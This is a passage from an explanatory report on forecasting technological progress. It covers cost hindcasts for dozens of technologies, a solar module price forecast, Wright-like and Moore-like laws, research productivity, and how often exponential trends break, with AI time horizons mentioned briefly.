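With θ = 0.63, a shock that raises the cost by 10% this year adds roughly another 6% next year, and cost changes in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.45. Some of this correlation may be an artefact of the data, because many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging correlates consecutive changes even when the underlying shocks are independent.

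The full formula is longer, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a follow-up on 51 of the same technologies, give a simple approximation for long records and long horizons. The carry-over multiplies the expected squared error by

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

For θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, so a typical error is about 38% larger than it would be without carry-over.

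Farmer and Lafond used the same value of θ for every technology, because most of the series have too few years for separate estimates. When they tried estimating θ separately, eight technologies came out at about 1 or −1, a sign that the estimation had failed. The other 45 averaged 0.27, but that value still made the predicted errors too small. Farmer and Lafond therefore simulated the hindcasts with different values and chose 0.63, which made the simulated errors as large as the real ones.

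The gap between 0.27 and 0.63 suggests that runs of good and bad years are not the whole explanation. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they also use the term to raise the predicted errors to the observed level. Changes in the drift would enlarge the errors too, so θ may partly reflect trend breaks.

### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond took the first six years of each series, which contain five yearly changes, and calculated the drift and volatility. They used these to forecast every later year in the record. Then they moved the six-year window forward one year and repeated the process until they reached the end. Five changes are very few, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. The procedure produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

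They then put all the errors on one scale by dividing each by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that number of years. If the model is right, the rescaled errors of a two-year forecast for milk and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors come from the same distribution, a Student t. It resembles a normal curve but has fatter tails, because five changes give only a rough estimate of the volatility.

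The real forecast errors were close to the Student t distribution. It is hard to say how close they should have been, because the forecasts overlap and one jump in a price spoils many of them at once. The researchers therefore simulated 10,000 artificial datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, and ran the same hindcasts on each. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the artificial datasets were further from the Student t distribution than the real data, depending on how the researchers measured the distance, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With θ = 0.25, about 1% or fewer were further away, so they rejected that value.

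Some of this agreement was bound to happen, since they had chosen θ to match the size of the errors. But a single value of θ had to work for all twenty horizons, and there was no guarantee that any value would. At one and two years ahead, the observed errors were somewhat larger than predicted, though within the range the simulations allowed. From three to twenty years ahead, they were very close to the predictions.

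They also tried windows of 4 to 16 yearly changes. The errors shrank as the window grew, roughly as the formula predicts. For a ten-year forecast, τ + τ²/m falls from 35 with the shortest window to about 16 with the longest. This is probably the best evidence in the study that trends last. If drifts changed every few years, old data would be misleading and a longer window would not help much. However, only 20 of the 53 series are long enough for the 16-year window.

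The study found no statistically significant bias in forecasts of 11 years or less. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast. Farmer and Lafond warn that the longer forecasts come from far fewer technologies. Only 20 series are long enough for a 12-year forecast, and only nine for a 20-year one. Milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, and six series (milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and photovoltaics) supply more than half.

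Giving each technology equal weight did not change the results much, so milk is not responsible for them. Neither did discarding a random half of the technologies, a test repeated 10,000 times. The results also held with the forecast horizon extended from 20 to 73 years, although every forecast beyond 34 years is for milk. Simulated shocks with occasional extreme values increased the errors mostly over short periods, so such shocks could not explain why the long-range errors were twice as large as the simple formula predicted.

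### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then used the method to forecast the price of solar modules (panels), excluding installation. A module cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen to $0.82. The forecast used the 33 yearly changes up to 2013, which have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15.

Forecasting from 2013 to 2030 means that τ = 17. The median forecast is 0.82 · e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars. The simple formula gives

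17 + 17²/33 = 25.8,

and the full formula with carry-over raises this to 47.4. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore 0.15 · √47.4 = 1.03, and the 95% interval runs from 2 cents to $1.13. For the price to be above $0.82 in 2030, the logarithm would have to end up 1.7 above the median forecast. That is 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%.

The other technologies affected this forecast only through θ, since the drift and volatility came from solar's own record. Without the carry-over, the same calculation gives a probability of about 1.3%, so the evidence from other technologies made a price rise about four times as likely. It also gave some assurance that forecasts of this type had worked before.

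The same method can estimate when a price will cross a threshold. Suppose a rival technology costs a third as much as solar and its price has no trend. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after ln 3 / 0.10 = 11 years. More volatility in either price does not change that date, but it makes both an early and a late crossing more likely.

The median forecast for 2025, twelve years after the forecast began, was $0.25 in 2013 dollars, or about $0.34 in 2025 dollars. Actual prices were lower. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency, put 2025 prices in Europe at $0.15 for high-efficiency modules and $0.27 for bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and make up most of the market. The cheapest type sold for $0.07 in early 2026. All three prices are inside the 95% interval. The two 2025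 prices imply a drift of between −0.12 and −0.17 since 2013, compared with −0.10 in the forecast.

The comparison is rough because the $0.82 was an average selling price from market research firms, whereas the later prices are for Europe. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) has to join similar sources to get a continuous series, and uses European prices from 2010 on. But other figures also show prices falling faster than forecast. According to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, the global average module price has dropped by 75% since 2017. At 10% a year, it would have dropped by 55 to 60%.

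Recent prices may also exaggerate how much cheaper modules have become to make. Dardour and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and often sold modules near or below cost. They think prices had reached a floor by the end of 2025. In April 2026 China ended a 9% tax refund on exported modules, which raised prices abroad. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that prices had fallen dramatically since 2022 but were roughly stable in early 2026. Still, the price of bifacial modules would have to roughly quadruple by 2030 to exceed its 2013 level.

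So the forecast has done well, although prices fell faster than its median. One success doesn't show that 5% was the right probability, since a forecast of 1% or 15% would have done equally well so far. The hindcasts are much better evidence on that point.

An appendix to the same study extrapolated three decades of 42.5% annual growth in solar energy production and forecast that solar would supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027. That forecast will almost certainly fail, because at the end of 2025 the world had about 2,400 gigawatts of solar capacity, enough for roughly a tenth of its electricity and perhaps 4% of its energy. Farmer and Lafond had not tested this extrapolation on other technologies, and they warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

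### How technologies get into the database

Farmer and Lafond searched the literature for data and chose technologies mainly by whether data was available. People are more likely to collect decades of cost data on a product that succeeded than on one abandoned after five years. Lafond and colleagues point out that the database is a collection of published experience curves, not a representative sample. These curves relate a product's cost to the total amount produced, and researchers have little reason to publish one for a product whose cost never fell.

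Many of the chemical series stop at about the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. An arbitrary end date need not cause bias, but this one came just before the oil embargo of 1973. The price of US coal changed more between 1973 and 1974 than at any other time in the 125-year record of McNerney and colleagues, who cite a government study attributing the change to the embargo and the threat of a miners' strike. Ethylene, benzene and many of the other chemicals are made from oil and gas, so their cost trends very probably broke as well. The hindcasts miss any such breaks because the data end too soon.

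The test for improvement may also favour trends that lasted, because it used each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 8% a year for ten years and then rises by 8% a year for ten. Its average change is close to zero, so the test would exclude the technology. But a forecaster at the ten-year mark would have predicted that the steady improvement would continue, and would have been badly wrong.

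Costs do sometimes reverse like this. According to McNerney and colleagues, the cost of building a coal-fired power plant in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off, with pollution controls causing at least part of the rise. These plants were not among the 66 technologies. If someone had added their costs from 1950 to 1990, the fall and rise could easily have cancelled out, and the study would then have left out one of the clearest trend breaks in the energy industry.

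It is hard to say how much this matters. The test removed a fifth of the technologies, several of which are commodities that probably never had a strong trend, and leaving those out does little harm. For the others, we cannot tell from an average over the whole record whether the cost once fell steadily. A fairer procedure would apply the test at each forecast date, using only earlier data. A technology would then stay in the study if it looked promising at the time, whatever happened to it later.

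Discarding random halves of the data shows that the results do not depend on a few unusual technologies, but it does not address any of these problems. Each half comes from the same 53 technologies, so if the full set over-represents lasting trends, each half will tend to as well.

These biases mostly point in the same direction. Forecasters do not know in advance which technologies will turn out well, so they should expect larger errors than the hindcasts had, and more cases in which progress falls short. The bias towards slower progress after 11 years is therefore probably larger than the hindcasts showed.

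### Trend breaks inside the error

Farmer and Lafond see several clear trend breaks in their data but do not model them, and their equation keeps drift constant. When a technology's drift did change, the hindcasts were wrong, and those errors were among the ones they used to choose θ. The resulting forecast ranges therefore allow for breaks about as large and as common as those in the data. They do not include a hazard rate for breaks, and nobody could calculate one from the ranges alone.

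The forecast ranges are so wide that a technology could stop improving and its cost could still fall within them. Suppose we forecast the cost of a technology with solar's drift and volatility ten years ahead, using five yearly changes. If improvement stopped on the day of the forecast, the cost would end up about 2.7 times as high as the median forecast. That is an error of 1.0 in the natural logarithm, which is within the predicted standard deviation of 1.07.

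For transistors, the same ten-year halt would produce an error of 5.0 in the logarithm, about three times the predicted standard deviation of 1.7. Transistors improved five times as fast as solar modules but were less than twice as volatile, so a halt would be much easier to distinguish from a run of bad years.

Most of the 53 technologies improved slowly, and for many the yearly fluctuations were as large as the yearly progress. A fair number of the trends could have stalled for several years and the hindcast errors would still have been consistent with the formula. So although the hindcasts show how far costs strayed from their trends, we would have to look for breaks in each series to find out how often the trends broke.

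## Wright-like trends and the growth of inputs

The hindcasts of the 53 technologies used only past costs and dates. But transistors became cheaper as companies made more of them every year, built bigger factories and paid more engineers, not simply because time passed. If costs fall because of this activity, a steady trend will last only while the activity keeps growing, and the technologies with steady trends may largely be those whose industries were growing.

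### How growing production creates a steady trend

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how aircraft became cheaper to build as manufacturers built more of them. A *Wright-like law* extends this to other products. It is the claim that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of *cumulative production*, the number of units ever made. As a formula,

p = a · Z^(−b), or ln p = ln a − b · ln Z,

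where p is the unit cost, Z is cumulative production and a is a constant. The *experience exponent* b determines how fast the cost falls. Doubling Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% fall per doubling means that b is 0.32.

Time does not appear in this formula, but a trend in time follows from it if production grows steadily. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, so that ln Z = ln Z₀ + rt. Then

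ln p = constant − b · r · t.

This is a Moore-like law with a drift of −b · r, meaning that log cost falls each year by the experience exponent times the growth rate of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues credit this observation to Sahal (1979).

If a product's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production grows by 30% a year, then r is ln 1.3, or 0.26. The drift is −0.32 × 0.26 = −0.084, and the cost falls by about 8% a year. If that growth slows to 5% a year, the drift becomes −0.016 and the cost falls by 1.6% a year. Each doubling still cuts the cost by 20%, but a doubling now takes 14 years instead of less than three. A plot of cost against time would show a trend break, but a plot of cost against cumulative production would still be a straight line on logarithmic scales.

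The bend would be gradual, because cumulative production keeps rising after yearly production levels off. If the factories in this example stopped expanding after a long period of 30% growth, the cost would fall by 6.5% in the first year, 3.6% in the fifth and 2.3% in the tenth.

The table applies Sahal's identity to some of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied. If the identity holds, the last two columns should match. The table omits minus signs.

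| Technology | Growth of cumulative production (r) | Experience exponent (b) | Fall in cost per doubling | b · r | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.58 | 0.85 | 44% | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 38% | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Photovoltaics | 0.32 | 0.38 | 23% | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.24 | 0.38 | 23% | 0.092 | 0.099 |
| Laser diodes | 0.82 | 0.27 | 17% | 0.222 | 0.293 |
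| Wind turbines | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5% | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| Milk | 0.007 | 2.59 | 83% | 0.018 | 0.020 |

Milk has by far the largest fall per doubling of these seven, but it has the smallest drift because a doubling takes about a century at its rate of growth.

### Forecasting with production instead of time

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six laws on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. The first three were a Moore-like law, a Wright-like law, and a Wright-like law with a one-year delay. In the fourth, cost depends on the current year's production, as it would if larger factories were cheaper to run. The fifth combined time and cumulative production, and the sixth combined current and cumulative production.

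The Wright-like law forecast best, and the Moore-like law did nearly as well. The Moore-like law's errors grew slightly faster with the length of the forecast, but this difference was on the borderline of statistical significance. The law based on current production did worse over short periods. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as these differences between laws, so for a forecaster, knowing which technology is involved matters much more than choosing the right law.

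Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies using Farmer and Lafond's method for Moore-like laws. The main difference was that they related each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log cumulative production. The two laws' forecast errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size. The Wright-like law was slightly more accurate overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

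That is a surprisingly small advantage over forecasting from time alone, given that the Wright-like forecasts used the actual later production figures. A forecaster in 1990 would also have had to forecast how many solar panels manufacturers would make by 2005.

Their formula for the expected squared error explains why:

σ² · (τ + (τ²/m) · r_f² / (r_p² + s²)).

Here σ is the volatility around the Wright-like law, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of past yearly changes. The average growth rate of cumulative production is r_p in the past and r_f in the future, and s is the standard deviation of past growth. If growth never varies, the last fraction equals 1 and the formula is the same as for a random walk with drift. The Wright-like law has an advantage only when growth is uneven, because the variation shows how cost responds to production. The fraction is 0.85 for solar panels and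 above 0.99 for styrene, the raw material of polystyrene.

Cumulative production is smooth because one bad year barely changes a sum over many years. In the data on primary aluminium, yearly growth had a standard deviation of 0.26 for production but only 0.04 for cumulative production.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to four energy technologies. Its hindcasts again used actual later production. Most later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell within the 95% intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record is short and erratic. The paper also cites roughly 6,000 hindcasts on 50 technologies in support of the method, but these come from the earlier studies and so are not independent confirmation.

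Way and colleagues also compared the actual fall in the cost of solar installations between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from nine teams of energy modellers. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and no projection reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many such models include a *floor cost*, a level below which the modeller assumes that cost will never fall, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. By including a floor, the modellers in effect predicted that the trend would break. But solar is a favourable example for trend forecasters because, as Way and colleagues also note, most technologies show no lasting fall in cost.

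Smaller and more recent tests have not settled which law is better. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, fitted both to the working lives of spacecraft sent to other bodies in the solar system. The Wright-like curve fitted very slightly better, with a root-mean-square error of 2.459 against 2.485, but they measured only the fit to past data. *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) applied the laws to 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017 and got conflicting results. It used national income per person as its measure of scale and experience, so it provides little evidence about the cost of particular products.

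Solar panels since 2013 provide a rough test, because production growth has slowed. World solar capacity grew from about 140 gigawatts at the end of 2013 to about 2,400 at the end of 2025, or 27% a year, compared with 37% in the data of Lafond and colleagues. Under a Wright-like law with their exponent, the drift in price should have weakened to about −0.09, but the European prices in the previous section imply −0.12 to −0.17. This favours the Moore-like law only weakly, because the gap is between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations of a twelve-year forecast and manufacturers were selling modules near or below cost.

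### Why the data rarely separate time from production

Suppose that cost depends on both:

ln p = constant − c · t − b · ln Z.

If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, the drift is −(c + b · r). The data determine that sum but not how it divides into c and b · r. For solar, every combination that adds up to 0.121 fits equally well. The combinations give very different forecasts once production slows, as these three do for growth of 5% a year:

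| Cause of the past trend | Fall in cost per year at 37% growth | Fall in cost per year at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 11% | 11% |
| Half time, half production | 11% | 7% |
| Production only | 11% | 2% |

Nagy and colleagues tested a law of exactly this form. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Because time and production rise together, small fluctuations in the data determine how much progress the fit attributes to each, and that split changes from one forecast date to the next.

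Technologies whose production stopped growing would be the most informative, but they are largely missing from the data. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few of them to distinguish the two laws. Most records start long after a product was invented, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how many units companies had already made. They assumed that production had always grown at its average rate in the record, which makes the early part of each series exponential by construction. Because of this method, they had to remove electric cookers, whose production did not grow.

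Technologies whose production grew very unevenly provide the next best evidence. For two of these, wind turbines and laser diodes, b · r is well below the measured drift. We would expect this if costs fell at a similar pace regardless of production, because years of rapid growth count most in the estimate of b. But the two figures nearly agree for titanium sponge, whose production also grew unevenly. Each technology has fewer than 20 years of data, so the estimates are too noisy to settle whether costs depend on production. Learning may also take more than a year to affect costs, which would make production look less important than it is.

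Falling costs could also cause production to grow. Suppose a product becomes 8% cheaper every year for reasons unrelated to production volume, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by about 3%. Production will then grow by nearly 30% a year. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find a Wright-like law, with cost falling 21% per doubling, although nobody has learned anything from making the product. If the market then became saturated, the cost would still fall by 8% a year.

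Some evidence suggests that progress can continue without rapid growth in production. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee (2015), who described technologies that improved substantially before companies had made many units. They also cite a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues, which measured experience by the number of patents and found exponential falls in cost even where patenting did not grow exponentially. But laboratory work done before mass production starts is also an input, so such cases are much weaker evidence against effort as the cause of progress than against production as the cause.

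Way and colleagues take roughly this view. They think cumulative production goes along with the things that lower costs, such as research and general effort, and is easier to measure, but does not lower costs itself. They ran their energy forecasts with both laws and reached similar overall conclusions.

### The research behind Moore's law

The original Moore's law, about transistors on a chip, is the usual example of a trend that seems to depend only on time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at the research that went into it. They start from an identity:

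growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that the number of researchers needed to double chip density had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Since density kept doubling at about the same pace, research productivity, meaning the percentage growth that each researcher contributes, must have fallen by a factor of 18, or about 7% a year. The line on the log chart stayed straight because the industry hired more researchers about as fast as each became less productive.

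Suppose that the number of researchers had stayed constant, and that research productivity depends only on how dense chips already are, falling by about 13% with each doubling. Every doubling would then have taken about 14% longer than the one before. If the first took two years, the sixth would have taken almost four. Moore's law would have slowed this much within about 13 years, without any physical limit or any change in how hard people worked.

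Beyond chips, Bloom and colleagues found rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews their evidence alongside other studies and describes the same pattern in varied fields. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that extended the analysis beyond the United States.

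The main criticism concerns how Bloom and colleagues define productivity. They count a constant percentage improvement as constant output. In 1971 a doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip, whereas today it adds tens of billions. If we counted transistors instead of percentages, each researcher would be vastly more productive than in 1971, and ideas would seem to have become easier to find. Which measure better reflects the difficulty of finding ideas is not obvious. For forecasting an exponential trend, though, percentages are the right measure, because a straight line on a log scale requires the same percentage improvement every year. As Nintil explains, Bloom and colleagues take steady progress as given and calculate how much research effort it requires.

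A more serious problem for forecasters is that the industry may not have needed all of the 18-fold increase in researchers. Chip sales grew enormously, and rich companies can afford large laboratories. Some of the additional researchers probably duplicated work at rival firms or worked on goals other than density. If so, the calculation above exaggerates how quickly progress would have slowed with constant staff. But the additional researchers probably contributed something, since companies had strong reasons not to pay for them otherwise.

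### Base rates that hold only while inputs grow

If inputs drive costs, a base rate of trend breaks taken from technologies with growing inputs applies only while inputs grow. At the 5% annual hazard rate used earlier, a trend whose inputs keep growing has a 77% chance of lasting five years. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the inputs level off, the chance that the trend lasts five years with its inputs still growing is (0.95 × 0.90)⁵, or 46%.

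The 46% may be too low. Some technologies in the reference class probably had inputs that levelled off too, and the 5% would already include the resulting breaks, so adding the full 10% would count them twice. How much to add depends on how many of those industries were still expanding when their records ended. Nearly all were in the data of Lafond and colleagues, because the researchers kept only technologies whose production grew over the record as a whole. A trend would also bend only gradually after its inputs levelled off, so a forecast for the next year or two would change much less than a ten-year forecast.

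Growing inputs are not always enough to keep a trend going. American coal-fired power plants converted less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity in the 1880s. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over the next 80 years, then stayed between 32% and 34% for half a century, even though utilities kept building plants. McNerney and colleagues explain that the steam cycle in current designs could convert at most about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other parts leave 70% of that. Higher temperatures and pressures would have raised the limit, but the gains were too small to justify developing the necessary materials. European and Japanese plants continued to improve, so the American plateau had economic as well as physical causes.

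A forecaster therefore has to estimate both how long the inputs will keep growing and how long progress will keep responding to them in the same way. For AI, whose main inputs are computing power, money and research staff, the first estimate can be checked against budgets and construction plans. The second is harder to check directly, and the histories of other technologies are most useful there. Nagy and colleagues point out that if solar production suddenly sped up, costs would fall faster under a Wright-like law but at the same rate under a Moore-like law. Investment booms may therefore have caused some of the accelerations in a reference class, and those accelerations would be a poor guide to a technology whose investment is already growing as fast as it can.

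## How often exponential trends bend, stall or jump

Calculating a base rate from the history of technology requires counting breaks in past trends, and two people with the same data can get very different counts. They need to agree on definitions before they look at how each trend turned out.

### What counts as a break

A trend can appear to break only because of the scale on which it is plotted. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in technological progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and found one in airspeed records. Up to 1955 the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year, so when the British Fairey Delta 2 beat it by about 310 mph in 1956, AI Impacts counted this as 19 years of progress at once. It also found that the record rose by 129 mph a year from then on. On a logarithmic scale, both findings disappear. The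 record had grown by 6 to 7% a year since the Wright brothers, so the Fairey Delta 2 was only about five years early, and growth continued at nearly the same percentage rate until 1965.

The definition also needs a minimum size and duration. Suppose a change counts if the drift at least halves or doubles and stays there for five years. Whether anyone can detect such a change depends on the noise. The average of n yearly changes has a standard error of K/√n, where K is the volatility. For a halving of the drift μ to stand out by two standard errors, we need

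μ/2 > 2K/√n, or n > 16 · (K/μ)².

With Farmer and Lafond's figures, a slowdown takes about four years to detect for transistors and 36 years for solar modules, even if we knew the earlier average rate of improvement exactly. Runs of good and bad years would nearly double both numbers. A count of slowdowns will therefore miss many of those in slow, noisy trends.

A trend can track a single technique or a task that different techniques perform. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes how liquid-crystal monitors overtook cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and took the lead permanently in 2001. The end of the cathode-ray trend would appear in a count of techniques but not in a count of tasks, because screens kept getting sharper. METR's time horizon is a task trend, since a new way of training AI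 systems extends the same line. If a new technique restores the old pace only after a pause, the pause counts as a break only if it lasts at least the minimum duration.

Jumps need to be counted separately from changes in the growth rate, because a technology can suddenly reach a new level while its underlying growth rate stays the same. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does not count a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once as a jump, because the technology has only caught up with its trend. When measuring how long trends last, however, that century includes a very long stall.

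### Airspeed

The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 mph in 1903. Propeller aircraft took the speed record to 469 mph in 1939, jets took over in 1945, and a Lockheed YF-12 reached 2,070 mph in 1965. Over those six decades, the top speed doubled about every ten years. Growth then almost stopped. Lockheed's SR-71 raised the record by 6% in 1976, and no one has beaten it since.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the stall in the airspeed record to a technical limit and a lack of money. The last type of engine reached its limit at about 2,200 mph (3,500 km/h), and no government wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for the next type. Faster flight was possible, since the X-15 reached 4,520 mph in 1967, but that flight doesn't count towards this record because the X-15 used a rocket and a bomber had to carry it into the air. If the record had kept rising at its old pace, it would now be over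 130,000 mph, about five times the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

### Clock speed and transistor density

A processor's *clock speed* is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, took 740,000 steps a second and had about 190 transistors per square millimetre. A Pentium 4 of 2004 took 3.8 billion steps a second and had 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre. Over those 33 years, clock speed grew about 5,100-fold and density about 5,800-fold, so their lines on a logarithmic chart had almost the same slope.

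By 2022 the fastest desktop processors took 5.8 billion steps a second, only 53% more than in 2004. At the old pace, they would have taken about 400 billion. Yet Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from the same year, had 98 million transistors per square millimetre, or 88 times as many as the Pentium 4. That comparison favours the newer chip a little, because designers pack graphics and AI chips more densely than processors built for speed. Even so, density had kept roughly its old pace of one doubling every two and a half to three years. (Transistors per chip grew faster, because chips also became larger.)

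Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power in proportion to

C · V² · f,

where V is the voltage and C the capacitance, the charge that the transistor stores per volt. For decades, whenever engineers made transistors k times shorter and narrower, C and V each fell by a factor of k, and f rose by a factor of k. The power per transistor fell by k². Since k² times as many transistors fitted into the same area, the heat per square millimetre stayed constant.

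By about 2004 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would have leaked too much current while switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same step leaves the power per transistor unchanged and multiplies the heat per square millimetre by k². So manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but largely stopped raising the clock speed. They used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only with work that a program can divide into parts.

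### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked how much its sequencing centres spent per human genome. The cost fell throughout, but at three very different rates.

| Period | Cost per genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 33 months |

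The cost of DNA sequencing began to fall faster when the centres replaced machines that read about a hundred DNA fragments at once with machines that read millions. After 2011 the decline was slow and uneven, and a single drop in mid-2015 cut the cost by two thirds. These changes in pace help explain the high volatility of DNA sequencing costs in Farmer and Lafond's data.

From about 2007 to 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome fell roughly as fast as METR's time horizon has grown. Extending the pre-2007 trend to 2022 would have predicted about $14,000 per genome, 27 times the actual cost, while extending the 2007–2011 trend would have predicted a hundredth of a cent.

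### From histories to a hazard rate

With a constant hazard rate λ, the likelihood is e^(−λt) for a trend that is still unbroken after t years and λ · e^(−λt) for one that broke at that point. Statisticians call unfinished cases *censored*, since we know only that they have lasted at least this long. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the trends gives

λ^d · e^(−λT),

where d is the number of breaks and T is the total number of years observed, including those of unfinished trends. This is largest when

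λ = d / T.

The cases above and the yearly ratings of the best chess programs are a small set of examples. Chess ratings are already logarithmic, because each additional point multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, which reports AI Impacts' findings, Grace (2020) describes the chess series as so smooth that being four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out.

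| Series | Observed | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | 1903–1965 | 62 | Slowdown |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 33 | Slowdown |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | 2001–2007 | 6 | Acceleration |
| Transistor density | 1971–2022 | 51 | No break yet |
| Chess program ratings | 1984–2018 | 34 | No break yet |

The finished trends alone had three breaks in 101 years, or 3.0% a year. Including the unfinished trends lowers the rate to three breaks in 186 years, or 1.6% a year, and raises the chance that a trend lasts ten more years from 74% to 85%. Long-lived trends are the most likely to still be running when the data end, so leaving out unfinished trends removes many of the longest ones.

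These five series are only an illustration, and even in a random sample, three breaks would be far too few to estimate the break rate precisely. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.3% to 4.7% a year. With d breaks, the standard error is about 1/√d of the rate, so getting it down to 20% of the rate takes around 25 breaks.

The result also depends on which trends and breaks are counted. Sequencing followed a new trend from 2007 until it broke in 2011, then another that had lasted 11 years by 2022. Including both trends gives four breaks in 201 years, or 2.0% a year. Counting only slowdowns gives 1.5%. The airspeed record has been flat since 1965, but those 61 years should not count as survival, because the trend had already ended.

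The formula also assumes that records end for reasons unrelated to the trend. That would be false if researchers lost interest once progress stalled, and it is false by coincidence for the chemical cost records that end just before the oil embargo. The formula further assumes that λ is constant, whereas the age-only rules assume a hazard that falls as a trend gets older. In the example, the rate is 1.2% a year for the first 20 years of a trend and 2.0% after that, but these rates are based on one break and two breaks respectively, too few to show a real difference. A larger collection could test whether older trends are less likely to break.

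### Steps and waits

Sood and colleagues collected 804 usable years of performance data on 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best product on sale and counted any improvement, however small, as a step. Their model, Step And Wait, forecasts how large the next step will be and how long it will take to arrive.

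Average waits between improvements ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to 19.7 years for incandescent lamps, with a median of about 4.5 years, so flat stretches of several years are normal. If waits followed an exponential distribution, a technology with the median wait would have a 33% chance of no improvement in a given five-year period. The chance would be 78% for incandescent lamps and 2% for magnetic storage. Counting every five flat years as a break would therefore produce many supposed breaks in technologies that were progressing as usual.

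The researchers tested the model on the last five years of each series. Without additional information, such as data on competing technologies, its median error was 0.20 in the natural logarithm, or a factor of about 1.2. The error was 0.45 for an exponential trend and 0.24 for a forecast of no further change. So over five years, the typical technology stayed closer to its starting level than to its fitted exponential.

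That result is a useful warning for people who know only the successes of extrapolation. It comes from a single test period, 2005 to 2009, whereas Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts from many dates. But the sample includes technologies that were losing to rivals, such as cathode-ray monitors and dot-matrix printers, which the cost databases tend to lack. The forecasts could also be too low. All eight models in the detailed comparison underestimated the efficiency of LEDs, by an average factor of more than three, because LEDs suddenly improved much faster than before.

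The waits between steps cannot be converted into a hazard rate for the end of a trend, because in the model another step always comes eventually. A technology in the model can slow down but never stop for good.

### Counts of jumps

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct (carry electricity without resistance). It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled, and found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Many of these were in sparse or erratic data. Only 14 equaled more than a century of progress and clearly departed from an established trend. These 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for trends in general because it had looked for cases that were likely to contain jumps.

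Jumps are much rarer in fast trends when the threshold is set in years of progress. Ten years of progress is a 22% improvement for something that improves by 2% a year, but a billionfold improvement for something that doubles every four months. An AI system on that faster trend with a time horizon a thousand times longer than predicted would be only 3.3 years early, so AI Impacts would not count it as a jump.

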